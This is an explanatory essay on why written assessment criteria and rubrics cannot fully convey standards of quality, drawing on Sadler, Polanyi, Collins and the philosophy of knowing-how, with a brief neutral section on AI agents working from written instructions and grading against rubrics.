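# Tacit knowledge of quality and the limits of written assessment criteria

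## The claim and the terms it uses

People who judge essays, designs or professional reports can often recognise good work without being able to say fully what makes it good. They are using tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words or cannot. It causes problems when someone must tell others in advance what good work will look like. Many universities, for instance, give students a list of criteria with each assignment and then grade the work against it. From 1985 onward, the Australian assessment researcher D. Royce Sadler argued that such a list cannot convey a standard on its own, and that people who want to share a standard must also show examples of actual work.

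In an invented example, a housing charity wants to know whether to open a night shelter and orders the same report from two consultants. The brief has six requirements: at most twelve pages, a one-page summary, three options, a costing for each option, a source for every figure, and a clear recommendation. Both reports meet all six. The charity's director, who has read a few hundred such reports, accepts one and sends the other back. When a colleague asks why, she says that it doesn't hang together. She looks again and finds a more definite fault, which nobody had thought to rule out in the brief. The costings assume a shelter that opens all year, but the recommendation only makes sense for a winter one.

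In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) describes university teachers marking work that does well on every criterion but still strikes them as mediocre, and work they think brilliant although it is not outstanding on each criterion. His evidence comes from conversations with academics. Some recognised the experience at once, others after hearing it described in detail, and others later, when it happened in their own marking. He gives no count and claims only that such cases exist.

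The brief was careless about this particular fault. A better one would have caught it, and the director can add a seventh line tomorrow. Sadler claims that, for work of this kind, redrafting never makes the brief complete, because some later report will comply with all seven lines and fail for a reason that nobody listed.

### Criteria, standards and ways of judging

Sadler distinguishes between "criteria" and "standards", which people use almost interchangeably in ordinary speech. A criterion is a property that a judge looks at in a piece of work, such as coherence or accuracy. A standard is a level of quality that the work must reach. Someone who knows only that a report will be judged on accuracy still doesn't know how accurate it has to be. Criteria are preset when the assessor fixes and announces them before anyone does the work.

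He makes a similar distinction between quality and *a* quality. A quality is a single property, while quality without the article belongs to the work as a whole. A judge can be confident about the quality of a work while being rather vague about the properties behind it. The director's first remark, that the report didn't hang together, was a judgment of this second kind.

Some criteria are much easier to write down than others. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, calls a criterion sharp if there is an abrupt step from one state to another, such as from correct to incorrect, and fuzzy if the gradation is continuous. Originality is his example of a fuzzy criterion, since an essay can fall anywhere between wholly unoriginal and wholly original, and the word has no absolute meaning apart from its context. 石田 (Ishida, 2022), in *ロイス・サドラーによる鑑識眼アプローチの認識論*,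 a Japanese study of the theory of knowledge behind Sadler's work, explains that sharp criteria rest on an agreed system of interpretation, such as the axioms of mathematics. Fuzzy criteria lack such a system, so people need actual objects to point at before they can settle what the words mean.

A rubric is a written table or list of criteria, usually with a description of each level of performance. In the common table form each row is a criterion and each column a level. The text in a cell may be little more than a word of quantity (from "little if any evident" up to "an extremely high level"), or it may describe what work at that level typically looks like. The assessor picks the cell that fits best in each row. Many schemes then turn the choices into numbers and add them up. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on *n* criteria and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights that the assessor gave those criteria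 beforehand, the total is

*G* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 8, 6 and 9 out of ten, the work gets 7.6.

In analytic judgement, the assessor judges each criterion separately, then combines the results into a grade. In holistic judgement, the assessor forms a view of the work as a whole, places it on the grading scale, and then gives reasons. Those reasons also mention criteria, because it is hard to explain a verdict without mentioning some property of the work, but the assessor did not have to choose the criteria in advance. An emergent criterion is one that the assessor discovers to be relevant only when judging a particular piece of work. For the charity's director, the mismatch between the costings and the recommendation was an emergent criterion.

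The analytic and holistic methods both depend on what Sadler calls qualitative judgement, so they can't be divided into an objective method and a subjective one. In qualitative judgement, a person's brain is "both the source and the instrument for the appraisal", and there is no formula that a non-expert could apply instead. A marker who gives 8 out of 10 for coherence has still made a qualitative judgement, though a narrower one. Sadler calls this ability connoisseurship when someone has developed it to a high degree through experience of many cases.

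An exemplar is an actual piece of work that someone has chosen to show a level of quality. The report the director accepted could serve as one.

### The argument in steps

Sadler did not set his argument out as a numbered proof, but its parts, which he published over many years, fit together like this:

1. Experienced judges hold their standards largely as tacit knowledge.
2. Any list of criteria is a selection from a larger pool, so some work will turn on a property that is not on the list.
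3. The words in the list have no fixed level. "Well supported" does not settle how much support is enough.
4. Therefore written criteria cannot carry a standard on their own, and whoever wants to convey the standard must also show it in cases.

The word "largely" in the opening premise matters. In 1989 Sadler wrote that teachers have trouble describing exactly what they hope for, but little trouble recognising a fine performance in their students' work. That describes what teachers have so far failed to write down, and a critic can answer that they should try harder. By 2009 Sadler said that some of the characteristics judges use may be impossible to articulate even in principle, which is a much stronger claim and harder to support. A weaker form of the conclusion can hold without it. If the important part of a standard is still unwritten when somebody has to start work, that person has the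 same problem whether or not a more patient author could have written it.

The premise about selection and the premise about wording are independent, and a critic has to answer both. Sadler collected more than fifty properties that could matter in a piece of writing from published sources, and did not think he had them all. Even a complete list would leave open how much of each property the work needs. For example, Sadler's own sample description of high-quality writing includes the phrase "hangs together well", which is little help to readers who need the description because they don't already know how well is well enough. Conversely, even if every word on a short list had an exact, agreed meaning, a report could satisfy the whole list and fail on something outside it.

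The last step also doesn't follow from the premises, because even if words fall short, examples may not succeed. Sadler has to assume that people can learn from examples what they couldn't learn from descriptions, and this claim about learning needs its own evidence. His 1989 paper treats descriptions and exemplars as working in combination, with neither sufficient alone. One exemplar can't define a level, because work of the same quality may take very different forms. For example, someone who has only the accepted shelter report might conclude that the director likes bar charts. Using more criteria also requires more exemplars.

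The conclusion leaves more room for written criteria than some of Sadler's later titles suggest. According to Ishida, the 1985 paper already allows that an evaluator needs some criteria before starting and can treat a few of them as fixed. On this view, evaluators go wrong when they refuse to consider anything else.

All of this assumes that the experienced reader has a standard worth conveying. If two equally experienced directors would have accepted different reports, they share no single standard that criteria or examples could convey. Sadler assumes for the sake of argument that each piece of work has a "true" appraisal which different methods approximate, and concedes that this begs the question of what such an appraisal could be. A qualitative judgement can be checked only against another qualitative judgement, so the extent to which judges agree is an empirical question important to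 the whole case.

### How Sadler came to it

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whom Sadler names as the strongest influence on his thinking. Sadler had taught mathematics and science and done statistical work for education researchers before a 1980 sabbatical in the United States led him to more philosophical questions.

In 1985 he argued that people first recognise something as good and arrive at criteria afterwards, when they explain the verdict. That same year he left his university for a year to help Queensland's schools move from ranking pupils against each other to grading them against set levels. In 1987 he proposed specifying those levels through both descriptions and exemplars. In the 1989 paper he argued that students need roughly their teacher's idea of quality if they are to correct their own work while they produce it. In 2009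 he criticised the preset criteria that universities had by then widely adopted. In 2014 he extended the criticism to codification, his word for any explicit written description of a standard, from the rubric for one essay to a national statement of what graduates should be able to do.

This looks like a change of mind, since other researchers often trace rubric-based assessment to Sadler's 1987 and 1989 papers. Ishida finds that Sadler's recommended methods changed but his underlying view of judgement did not. The 1989 paper supports this finding, as it already contains the complaint that criterion sheets, though helpful, frustrate teachers who use them regularly, because the sheets are inflexible and teachers keep wanting to use criteria that aren't on them.

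### What the argument covers

Sadler limits the argument to open-ended tasks, which he calls "divergent". These tasks have no single correct or best answer, and no recipe reliably leads to high-quality work. They include essays, field reports, design projects and clinical consultations, but not questions with an answer key. Two pieces of divergent work can differ greatly in structure and character and still deserve the same grade, and in many subjects teachers hope for this variety.

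He also excludes some tasks that look open-ended. A student may be completely free to design a method for solving a class of technical problems, but the assessor may care only about whether the method works, how much time and other overhead it takes, and how well it handles difficult test cases. Quality then means only correctness, efficiency and robustness, all of which can be settled by counting, measuring and standard tests, and the assessor can and must set the criteria beforehand.

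The exclusion applies only if nothing of value lies outside the measured criteria, a condition Sadler states in passing. Whether this condition holds depends more on what people want from the work than on its field. If a routine for sorting records only has to be correct, fast and hard to break, a written specification can contain the entire standard. If other programmers will have to read and change the routine later, readability also matters, and readability is fuzzy. Deciding which situation applies is itself a judgement about quality. Open-ended work usually has some sharp requirements too, such as a page limit or a referencing style, and nothing in Sadler's argument counts against writing those down.

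The 2009 paper alone is limited to rubrics that have a separate judgement for each criterion. It excludes holistic rubrics, in which a paragraph describes typical work at each grade and the assessor chooses the paragraph that fits best. The premise about selection has less force against holistic rubrics because they don't tie the assessor to a fixed list, but the premise about wording still applies.

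### Written instructions for AI agents

The same question arises when an AI agent does the work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. It is typically built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Given the shelter brief, an agent could search for figures, work out the costings in a spreadsheet, draft the report and deliver it without anyone looking in between. Its written instructions are the request and any standing guidance that the user or developer has supplied as text. A language model can also grade work against a rubric. It produces a score or a verdict for each criterion, often with a short reason, and a formula may turn the scores into a total. In Sadler's terms, this is an analytic procedure with preset criteria. If the charity's director gives an agent only her six-line brief, the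 agent has to rely on those six lines and whatever the model learned in training about reports in general. The brief doesn't include what she has learned from a few hundred shelter reports, unless she writes it down or attaches some of the reports.

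## What experienced judges know and cannot say

The charity's director could try to write down what she has learned from a few hundred shelter reports. How much of it she could put into words depends on what she does when she judges a report, and on why that knowledge is hard to express.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

According to Sadler, qualitative judgements have some or all of five features. The judge uses several interlocking criteria at once, so the pattern they make matters as well as the amount of each. At least some of the criteria are fuzzy. She picks the few she uses from a much larger pool. She often has no independent way to confirm the result. If she gives a number, she assigns it after reaching her verdict, and she doesn't reach that verdict by counting or measuring.

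Interlocking explains why it was hard to say what was wrong with the winter shelter report. The costings and the recommendation were each fine, but the problem was how they fit together. Sadler thinks that judging the parts of a work separately tends to make the appraisal less valid, because it leaves out how the parts relate.

Independent confirmation of a judgment would require a different method. Sadler's example is a computer program that counts commas, prepositions and uncommon words. A second reader is not a different method, even if the two readers never speak, because both use a trained brain in the same way. If they agree, that is evidence that they share a standard, but it doesn't show whether the standard is good.

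Nobody can attend to fifty criteria at once, so Sadler divides them into manifest criteria, which the judge consciously attends to, and latent criteria, which stay in the background. A latent criterion becomes manifest when something in the work departs far enough from what the judge expects. The director doesn't think about page order when she reads a report until page nine comes before page seven. This is how emergent criteria enter a judgement. The criterion then stays active for a while, and she is more likely to notice the same property in the next few reports. Sadler considers this normal and not unfair to the person whose work triggered it.

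Whether a judge notices a property depends on its salience, meaning how far it differs from what the judge considers normal. Judges' remarks mostly record departures from the usual, so a standard assembled from them can omit requirements that are usually met. Suppose every consultant the director has hired knew to leave out the names of shelter residents. She has never had to mention this requirement, so a list built from her comments would omit it, and a newcomer who had only the list might print the names.

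A competent judge also has metacriteria, Sadler's term for criteria about how to use criteria, including when to break a rule. Suppose the director normally wants equal attention to each of the three options. One report gives the third option two lines because the council has already refused planning permission for the site, and she is pleased with this. She could add an exception to her rule for options that are plainly no longer possible, but she would then rely on the consultant to recognise them.

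Sadler also observes that a teacher who marks the same piece twice may reach the same overall verdict but write different comments, and that several assessors may agree on a verdict for different reasons. He says both effects can be demonstrated but gives no figures. The agreement alone can't show which of two explanations is right. The harmless one is that a weak essay usually has many connected faults, and each marker mentions a few of them. Sadler leans towards this explanation, since he says elsewhere in the paper that when criteria are closely correlated, one list of weaknesses may help a student as much as another. The less comfortable one is that markers respond to something they wouldn't defend, such as neat handwriting, and find respectable reasons afterwards.

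### Why the standard moves

When teachers exchange student work and mark it together, Sadler calls their ability to judge it guild knowledge. Members can apply the standard, but outsiders have little access to it. The standard is fairly stable, but it isn't fixed even for members. Because teachers find it hard to judge a piece in isolation, they commonly look through a batch before grading any of it, and the batch then influences what they regard as barely satisfactory or excellent. Even after that, there are smaller effects: a marker may become more severe or more lenient, or carry an impression over from one piece to the next.

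Sadler suggests that these effects fit the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge things against a neutral point that shifts with experience. In a simplified example, suppose that a steady judge would rate a report at 6 out of 10, and that the neutral point is the average of the last four reports read. After reports worth 3, 4, 3 and 4, the neutral point is 3.5 and the new report looks good, at 2.5 above it, but after reports worth 8, 7, 8 and 7, the neutral point is 7.5 and the same report looks poor, at 1.5 below. Helson's theory also gives weight to older experience, so the ratings of a judge who has read hundreds of reports should vary less than this.

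Sadler describes a teacher's conception of quality as "quiescent and pliable" until fresh judging reconstitutes it. The director might therefore write out a more forgiving standard after a run of poor reports than after a run of good ones. His account also suggests that part of what she can't say in advance isn't settled in her mind until she has a report in front of her.

Sadler objects to teaching with standards that are tacit and relative to the class. A student needs to improve in absolute terms, and she can't learn how from a standard that shifts with her classmates' work. If only teachers know the standard, she also remains dependent on their verdicts.

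### Polanyi on knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi writes in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". He had developed the idea at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives a compact version. He argues that when people recognise or do something complex, they attend to the whole (focal knowing) while relying on its many particulars without attending to them in themselves (subsidiary knowing). Cyclists, for example, attend to the road while relying on many small muscular adjustments that they could not list.

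Polanyi thinks judgement by eye works the same way. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, yet almost any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only in a film of him walking. Polanyi groups medical diagnosis and the identification of insect species with these cases. Medical students read the list of symptoms in a textbook, but they can't use it until they have practised at the bedside.

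People who focus on the particulars lose sight of the whole, at least for the moment. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball, and an editor who checks a report for commas can reach the end with no idea whether it was convincing. But Polanyi says that taking a whole apart deepens people's understanding of it, provided that they then put it back together.

Polanyi's experimental evidence is narrower than his theory. In one experiment, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong syllables when questioned. So people can act on clues they can't report. But he adds that people could readily observe such clues once somebody had identified them, so the clues could be described.

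*Resonant Thoughts* (2020), a short post on *Personal Knowledge*, reproduces lines in which Polanyi calls the rules of an art maxims. Maxims help people who already have some practical knowledge of the art, but can't replace that knowledge. People learn the rest of a skill by example. An apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules that the master himself doesn't explicitly know. Sadler quotes this passage to support his view that students pick up criteria through shared experience of judging. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* gives more of the passage, including a condition Sadler leaves out, that the apprentice has to surrender "uncritically" to the imitation of another. If the director has an unreasonable dislike of one consultancy's house style, an apprentice who learns this way will probably acquire the dislike along with the standard.

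Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge*, accepts that tacit knowledge exists but rejects Polanyi's explanation of it. He sees no reason to suppose that recognition always works through clues. Someone who recognises a colour may have no further answer when asked how. Where there are clues, the person may be aware of them. Polanyi's own example is picking out his macintosh from twenty others. The owner may be looking straight at the way the sleeve meets the shoulder, and be able to say "because of how it looks here", but lack the tailor's vocabulary to describe it. Similarly, the director may be able to point to the paragraph where the report stops being coherent, even though she has no general term for what went wrong.

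Thornton also questions Polanyi's example about surgeons. Polanyi says that a thousand thin cross-sections of the body would fully determine where the organs lie, but wouldn't amount to the surgeon's knowledge, because a student must still assemble the slices in imagination. Thornton replies that if the slices, with information about how they fit together, fix the arrangement, it is hard to see why they don't make the knowledge explicit. I think both are partly right, since a document can contain all the relevant information in a form that a beginner can't use. Calling that information "unsayable" confuses a limit on what anyone can write with a limit on what a particular reader can do with it.

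### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject of tacit knowledge through a 1974 study of laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. He found no laboratory that had built a working one from published descriptions alone. The successful laboratories had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Builders kept some of the missing information secret, but they also hadn't known to pass on certain details, such as how short one electrical lead had to be. Once physicists understood that the lead's length mattered, they could write it down.

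Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. *On Understanding Expertise, Connoisseurship, and Experiential Knowledge in Professional Practice* (Nimkulrat, Niedderer and Evans, 2015) describes them as zones of increasing difficulty. Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten because people keep secrets or misjudge what others need to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and is harder to reach but still attainable in principle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living among those who have it. Collins holds that this last kind cannot be described explicitly.

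Cycling shows the difference between the somatic and collective kinds. For a rider who leans at an angle *θ* while travelling at speed *v*, a simplified condition for staying balanced in a curve of radius *r* is

tan *θ* = *v*² / (*gr*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Almost no cyclist knows this, and one who did couldn't work it out fast enough to use it. A machine could. Riding through city traffic also requires a sense of what other road users will expect and put up with, which varies from one city to another, and for Collins that part is collective.

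Much of what the director knows about shelter reports is relational. Her board will reject any scheme that relies on volunteers overnight, and the councillors who decide the funding read only the summary. A patient colleague could learn this from her in an afternoon and add it to the brief. Once she has noticed that the costings don't match the recommendation, that knowledge is relational too.

Somatic examples are more common where the judge relies on trained senses, as when a piano tuner hears that a string is flat or a radiologist sees something wrong on a scan. Philosophers' favourite case is the chick-sexer, who tells male from female chicks a day after hatching. According to Thornton, chick-sexers can sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy after four to six weeks of training, and at least 1,000 an hour with 98 per cent accuracy after some years. Thornton also points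 to a history of the trade in which learners often started from diagrams and outgrew them, which counts against accounts implying that chick-sexers have no idea how they do it. Part of the skill had been written down, but learners still needed weeks of practice to use it.

A judge needs collective knowledge to decide whether a report's tone will suit a council that has just cut its housing budget, or whether an essay is original, which depends on what others in the field have already written. A style guide can record some of these conventions, but it will go out of date, and somebody who knows the field has to notice when it has.

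A single criterion can involve all three kinds. When the director says that a report hangs together, she may be relying on a consistency check she could easily write down, a practised reader's feel for where an argument loses its thread, and a shared sense among housing professionals of which claims need defending. Some parts of "coherence" can therefore be written down, even if the whole cannot.

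Thornton objects that Collins's later work describes tasks and physical processes more than anything a person knows. For example, a formula that lets a machine balance a bicycle isn't what a cyclist has learned. The objection seems fair if Collins's work is meant to explain knowledge. It matters less to someone who only wants reports sorted correctly, because a description that achieves this is useful whether or not it matches how the expert thinks.

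### The case that knowing how is knowing facts

Polanyi and Collins both make it natural to think of a judge's skill as something other than knowledge of facts. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had argued for separating the two in the 1940s. He reasoned that if acting intelligently always required considering a fact first, then considering that fact would be another act that could be done well or badly, and doing it well would require considering a further fact, without end.

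Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected the division in their 2001 paper *Knowing How*. Against Ryle, they denied that a person has to separately consider a fact in order to use it. Someone who knows that a door opens when she turns the handle simply turns the handle. Their own argument starts from grammar. To know where to buy milk is to know, of some place, that one can buy milk there. "Knows how to" has the same form as "knows where to", so it should work the same way. On their view, as *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) sets it out, a person knows how to do something if she knows, of some relevant way, that it is a way for her to do it.

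On this view, the director knows that a certain way of reading reports is a way to tell good ones from bad. She doesn't need to be able to describe it, because she can point to it instead. A swimming teacher who demonstrates a stroke and says "this is a way for you to swim" has stated a fact, and a pupil who follows the demonstration can grasp that fact without being able to describe the angle of the elbow. The director can likewise state what she knows by reading a report aloud with a colleague and saying "like this".

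The pupil at the side of the pool may understand and believe the teacher, and still sink. Philosophers call this difficulty the sufficiency problem. Stanley and Williamson answer that one can know the same fact under different modes of presentation, which are roughly different ways of thinking of it. A man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire doesn't reach for water until he thinks of that person as "me". Similarly, they say, the swimmer and the pupil know the same fact, but only the swimmer knows it under a practical mode of presentation.

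Critics think this answer explains too little. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that practical modes can't adequately solve the sufficiency problem. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Know How*, a largely admiring review of Stanley's later book, criticizes him for saying surprisingly little about what "ways" are, although they are what the knowledge is about. Stanley and Williamson's later paper, *Skill* (2017), puts more weight on skill itself. A wine-taster knows that the wine is a Bordeaux through his skill at tasting. He can easily write that fact down, but doing so doesn't give anyone else the ability to identify the next wine.

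If, however, Stanley and Williamson are entirely right, it is wrong to argue that a judge's standard can't be expressed because it is a skill and skills aren't facts. But Sadler's conclusion concerns written criteria, and a reader learns very little from "good enough is like this" if the brief doesn't include the report that "this" refers to. Someone who can state a fact only by pointing at something still has to show that thing. Thornton, who defends Ryle against them, reaches much the same conclusion, since he holds that people can articulate tacit knowledge only through practical demonstration in context. The two sides disagree about what kind of knowledge this is, but a teacher could accept either view and still need examples.

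The need to point may not be permanent, because people can often replace pointing with a description once they have the vocabulary. "This colour" becomes a paint code, and "how it looks here" might become a tailoring term. Pointing can also fail. Polanyi says that a definition by pointing leaves a gap which the learner must bridge by an intelligent effort. Someone who points at a report points at its argument, length and typeface at once, and the learner has to work out which of them matters.

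### Three claims about what cannot be said

"Judges cannot state their standards" may mean that a particular judge can't state hers, that nobody has yet stated them, or that nobody ever could. Writers on tacit knowledge often move between these claims, which need quite different evidence.

The claim about individual experts is the easiest to support. The design theorist Donald Schön, whom Nimkulrat and colleagues quote, wrote that a competent practitioner makes "innumerable judgements of quality for which he cannot state adequate criteria". Sadler similarly discusses teachers who recognise good work but struggle to describe it. Other people may still be able to describe what an expert cannot. Sadler mentions researchers who derived marking criteria by statistically analysing how competent assessors judged, a method that doesn't require the assessors to explain themselves. Slow-motion study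 of athletes and cyclists can likewise identify movements that the performers couldn't have named.

To test whether anyone has yet stated an expert's standard, one could give the best available description to a capable newcomer and check whether she sorts new reports as the expert does. Researchers now also try to write such descriptions with language models. Even if every attempt so far has failed, a later one could succeed.

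The claim that nobody could ever state the standard needs an argument from principle, because no number of failed attempts can establish it. The organisation theorist Tsoukas (2002) makes this claim, saying that people can't convert tacit knowledge into something else and can only display it in what they do. Polanyi's argument for a similar view is that all words depend in the end on a reader's unspoken understanding of how they apply. That may be true, but it applies equally to "at most twelve pages" and "hangs together well", so it can't explain why the director has trouble with only the second. Collins's argument about collective knowledge does better because it singles out the criteria that depend on changing social conventions. Even so, people might be able to describe a changing convention accurately at any given moment, provided that a member of the group keeps revising the description.

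## Why a fixed list of criteria leaves quality out

Even if the charity's director could name everything she looks for in a report, she would still have to choose which properties to list in the brief and how to combine their scores into one verdict. Sadler's 2009 paper is mostly about problems with these two steps, so much of it would still apply if people could put all their tacit knowledge into words.

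### Six anomalies in marking

Sadler describes six ways that marking with preset criteria departs from the official procedure. They come from the same conversations with academics, not from a measured sample.

1. Markers don't work through the criteria one at a time. They form a view of the whole while noticing particular strengths and faults, and fill in the separate scores afterwards. Braddock, Lloyd-Jones and Schoer, whom Sadler quotes, described in 1963 how beginners settle on a total and then share out the points so that they add up to it.
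2. The total sometimes disagrees with the marker's view of the whole work. Some markers accept the total. Others trust their overall view more and adjust the scores until the total matches it, which they are reluctant to admit to students or colleagues.
3. Sometimes the marker knows the reason for the disagreement, which is that the work turns on a property missing from the list. The list is an implicit promise that nothing else will count, so she can't use that property in the grade or mention it in her explanation.
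4. Criteria that looked separate on paper run together in use. After scoring several of them, the marker may find that the next one has nothing left to describe.
5. Different teachers use different lists for the same kind of work, and hardly anyone asks whether the lists are equally good or would produce the same grade.
6. Markers who agree on a grade often disagree about the scores behind it, so the advice a student gets depends on who did the marking.

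Some of these problems come from the markers more than from the lists. A marker who decides the total first and works backwards isn't using the analytic method, so her grade isn't evidence of what that method would have produced. Sadler therefore also argues that even if faultless markers graded every piece of work both analytically and holistically, many pieces would still get two different grades. He calls the cause indeterminacy, meaning that the criteria and the rule for combining them aren't sufficient to produce a fully valid grade for every work. Unlike an ambiguity, which more information can clear up, indeterminacy can be removed only by changing the method or the problem.

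### What the list omits

Published lists of criteria for written work commonly have 6 to 12 items, so even a list of 12 omits about three quarters of the more than fifty criteria in Sadler's pool. Sadler calls this the sampling effect.

Teachers choose their sample with care, so the properties they omit presumably matter less often, but their effects add up. Suppose that a list omits 40 properties, that each determines the verdict on one report in 200, and that no verdict depends on more than one of them. Although each property seems too rare to list, together they determine the verdict on 40 reports in 200, or a fifth. If the director adds ten of them to her brief, a consultant has a lot more to read, and the other thirty still determine 15 per cent of verdicts.

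These numbers are invented, and the real effect may be smaller because criteria overlap. Sadler's 1989 paper lists coherence, cohesion, organization, logical ordering and transition separately, but a marker who scores coherence has already covered some of the other four. The fifty names are therefore not fifty independent properties. This weakens the sampling argument somewhat, although Sadler presents overlap and sampling as faults of the same method.

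People usually write a list of criteria before they see the work, although each criterion gets part of its meaning from the work a marker applies it to. Criteria can also overlap, so that one fault is counted more than once. If a list has six equally weighted criteria, and three of them are coherence, organization and clarity, one muddled argument can lower half the scores. Adding a line for "overall quality" makes this worse, because it counts everything on the list again. A student who tries to improve one property will often change others too. For example, she may be unable to change her vocabulary without changing her tone.

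Some properties are missing from lists of criteria because nobody has a good name for them. Sadler expects this particularly in developing fields, where people make new kinds of complex work. Critics may agree that a property of such work matters but have only a metaphor to describe it. In time they may settle on a word, perhaps borrowed from another language, and teach it with examples. Until then, the property can influence their judgments, but they can't list it as a criterion.

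Emergent criteria are more awkward, because the marker may be able to name the property once she has met it. Suppose the director had told both consultants that she would judge their reports only on the six requirements. When she finds the year-round costings attached to a winter recommendation, she can keep her promise and accept a report she can't use, or she can break it, and the consultant will reasonably complain. Or she can hide her objection by giving the report a low score for "a clear recommendation", although the recommendation was clear. Sadler points out the irony that teachers publish criteria to be open about their reasons, and then can stick to the criteria only by concealing the reason that mattered.

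An escape clause, such as "and anything else that affects whether we can use the report", would let the director reject the report honestly. Sadler says that criteria almost never include one. But such a clause would tell the consultant very little, and it would let a director find a new fault in every report from someone she disliked. Fixed criteria give some protection against a marker's personal tastes, and anyone who gives them up needs to find that protection elsewhere.

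### How the scores combine

Another example of the weighted sum uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Essay A scores 7 on all three criteria, and essay B scores 10, 4 and 4.

A: (0.5 × 7) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.2 × 7) = 7.0

B: (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 4) = 7.0

When scores on several criteria are added, a high score on one makes up for low scores on others. Two essays can therefore get the same mark even though few readers would think them alike.

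The same scores can produce different results depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose essay A scores at least 5 on every criterion but never reaches 9, while essay B scores 9 on one criterion and below 5 on another. A conjunctive rule sets a minimum for every criterion, so if the minimum is 5, A passes and B fails. A disjunctive rule requires a high score on at least one criterion, so if that score is 9, B passes and A fails. Someone choosing a safety manual would probably want the conjunctive rule, while the judge of a short-story prize might prefer the disjunctive one.

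Sadler suspects that markers intuitively use conjunctive and disjunctive rules, perhaps different ones at different grades, without being able to say which. The clearest case is an essay that barely addresses the question. If the marks for each criterion are added up, the essay still earns some for presentation and technique, but an experienced marker considers both irrelevant if the student has answered a different question.

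Adding up scores also makes markers look more consistent than they are. Three criteria scored from 1 to 5 allow 125 combinations, of which 19 give the middle total of 9 and only one gives the maximum of 15. If one marker gives 4, 3, 2 and another gives 3, 2, 4, they disagree on every criterion but reach the same total. This may explain some of the cases where markers agree on the grade but disagree on most of the reasons for it.

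Scoring this way also assumes that equal steps on a scale are equally valuable, so that raising accuracy from 2 to 4 counts as much as raising it from 8 to 10. But a report that goes from mostly wrong to half wrong is still useless, whereas removing the last few errors may make it fit to publish.

The director could fix some of this with a clear written rule, such as "at least 5 on everything". But Sadler doesn't recommend replacing addition with conjunctive or disjunctive rules, and he doubts that anyone could write a practical rule elaborate enough to reproduce an expert's judgement. His criticisms of addition don't apply where a marker looks over the pattern of scores before deciding on a grade.

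### Why separate scores miss interactions

An interaction occurs when the value of one property depends on another, as with the shelter report's year-round costings and winter recommendation.

No additive scheme can handle this if it scores the two separately. Let *c* be the score for the costings and *r* the score for the recommendation. The two consistent reports, one for a year-round shelter and one for a winter shelter, have a combined total of

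(*c*<sub>year</sub> + *r*<sub>year</sub>) + (*c*<sub>winter</sub> + *r*<sub>winter</sub>)

The two inconsistent reports have a combined total of

(*c*<sub>year</sub> + *r*<sub>winter</sub>) + (*c*<sub>winter</sub> + *r*<sub>year</sub>)

These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the director can't rank both consistent reports above both inconsistent ones, whatever scores and weights she chooses.

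She can get round the problem by adding a criterion for whether the costings match the recommendation. But six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and the criteria in any of them might interact. Covering them all would add 57 lines to the list. Most of those lines would never matter, but she could leave them out only if she knew beforehand which they were.

A human judge doesn't check 57 combinations either, and Sadler says it isn't clear how many the brain can handle. His case for holistic judgement requires only that an experienced reader tends to notice the combination that matters in a given report.

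### A test for a list

Sadler proposes a stringent test of whether a list of criteria covers enough. People try to find, create or adapt work that is undoubtedly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The more consistently they fail at both, the better the list represents quality.

The words "create or adapt" make the test quite demanding, because the director needn't wait for a bad report. She can take the report she accepted and replace its costings with the year-round ones. The altered report still meets all six requirements, so the brief fails the test. Anyone who writes a brief could spend half an hour doing this before sending it out. Finding no counterexample proves less than finding one, since someone more inventive might have succeeded.

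Finding outstanding work with a low score on one criterion is less decisive than Sadler suggests, because such work can still get the top grade. He says that a brilliant work would need to be outstanding on each criterion to get that grade, but this is true only if the grade requires nearly full marks. If it starts at 8.5, an essay with scores of 10, 8 and 6 gets 8.6 under the weights used above and qualifies. In a scheme like this, the better test is whether excellent work can end up with a low total.

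Both searches also need someone to judge holistically which works are good. So the test can show that a list disagrees with an experienced reader, but not that the reader is right.

### Formulas that do as well as experts

Psychologists have often found that statistical formulas predict more accurately than experienced experts. This was generally true in the studies Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954. Twenty-five years later, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes could find no study in which experts did better when both used the same codable information. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

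In one of the best-known comparisons, Meehl gave 29 clinical psychologists the results of a personality test, the MMPI, for 861 psychiatric patients. Each patient had 11 scores, and the psychologists rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Meehl chose this task because it should have favoured holistic judgement. Clinicians believed that the scores had to be read as a pattern, so adding them up ought to be a poor substitute.

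In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the ratings. He measured accuracy by correlation with the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical psychologist reached 0.28 and the best 0.39. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44.

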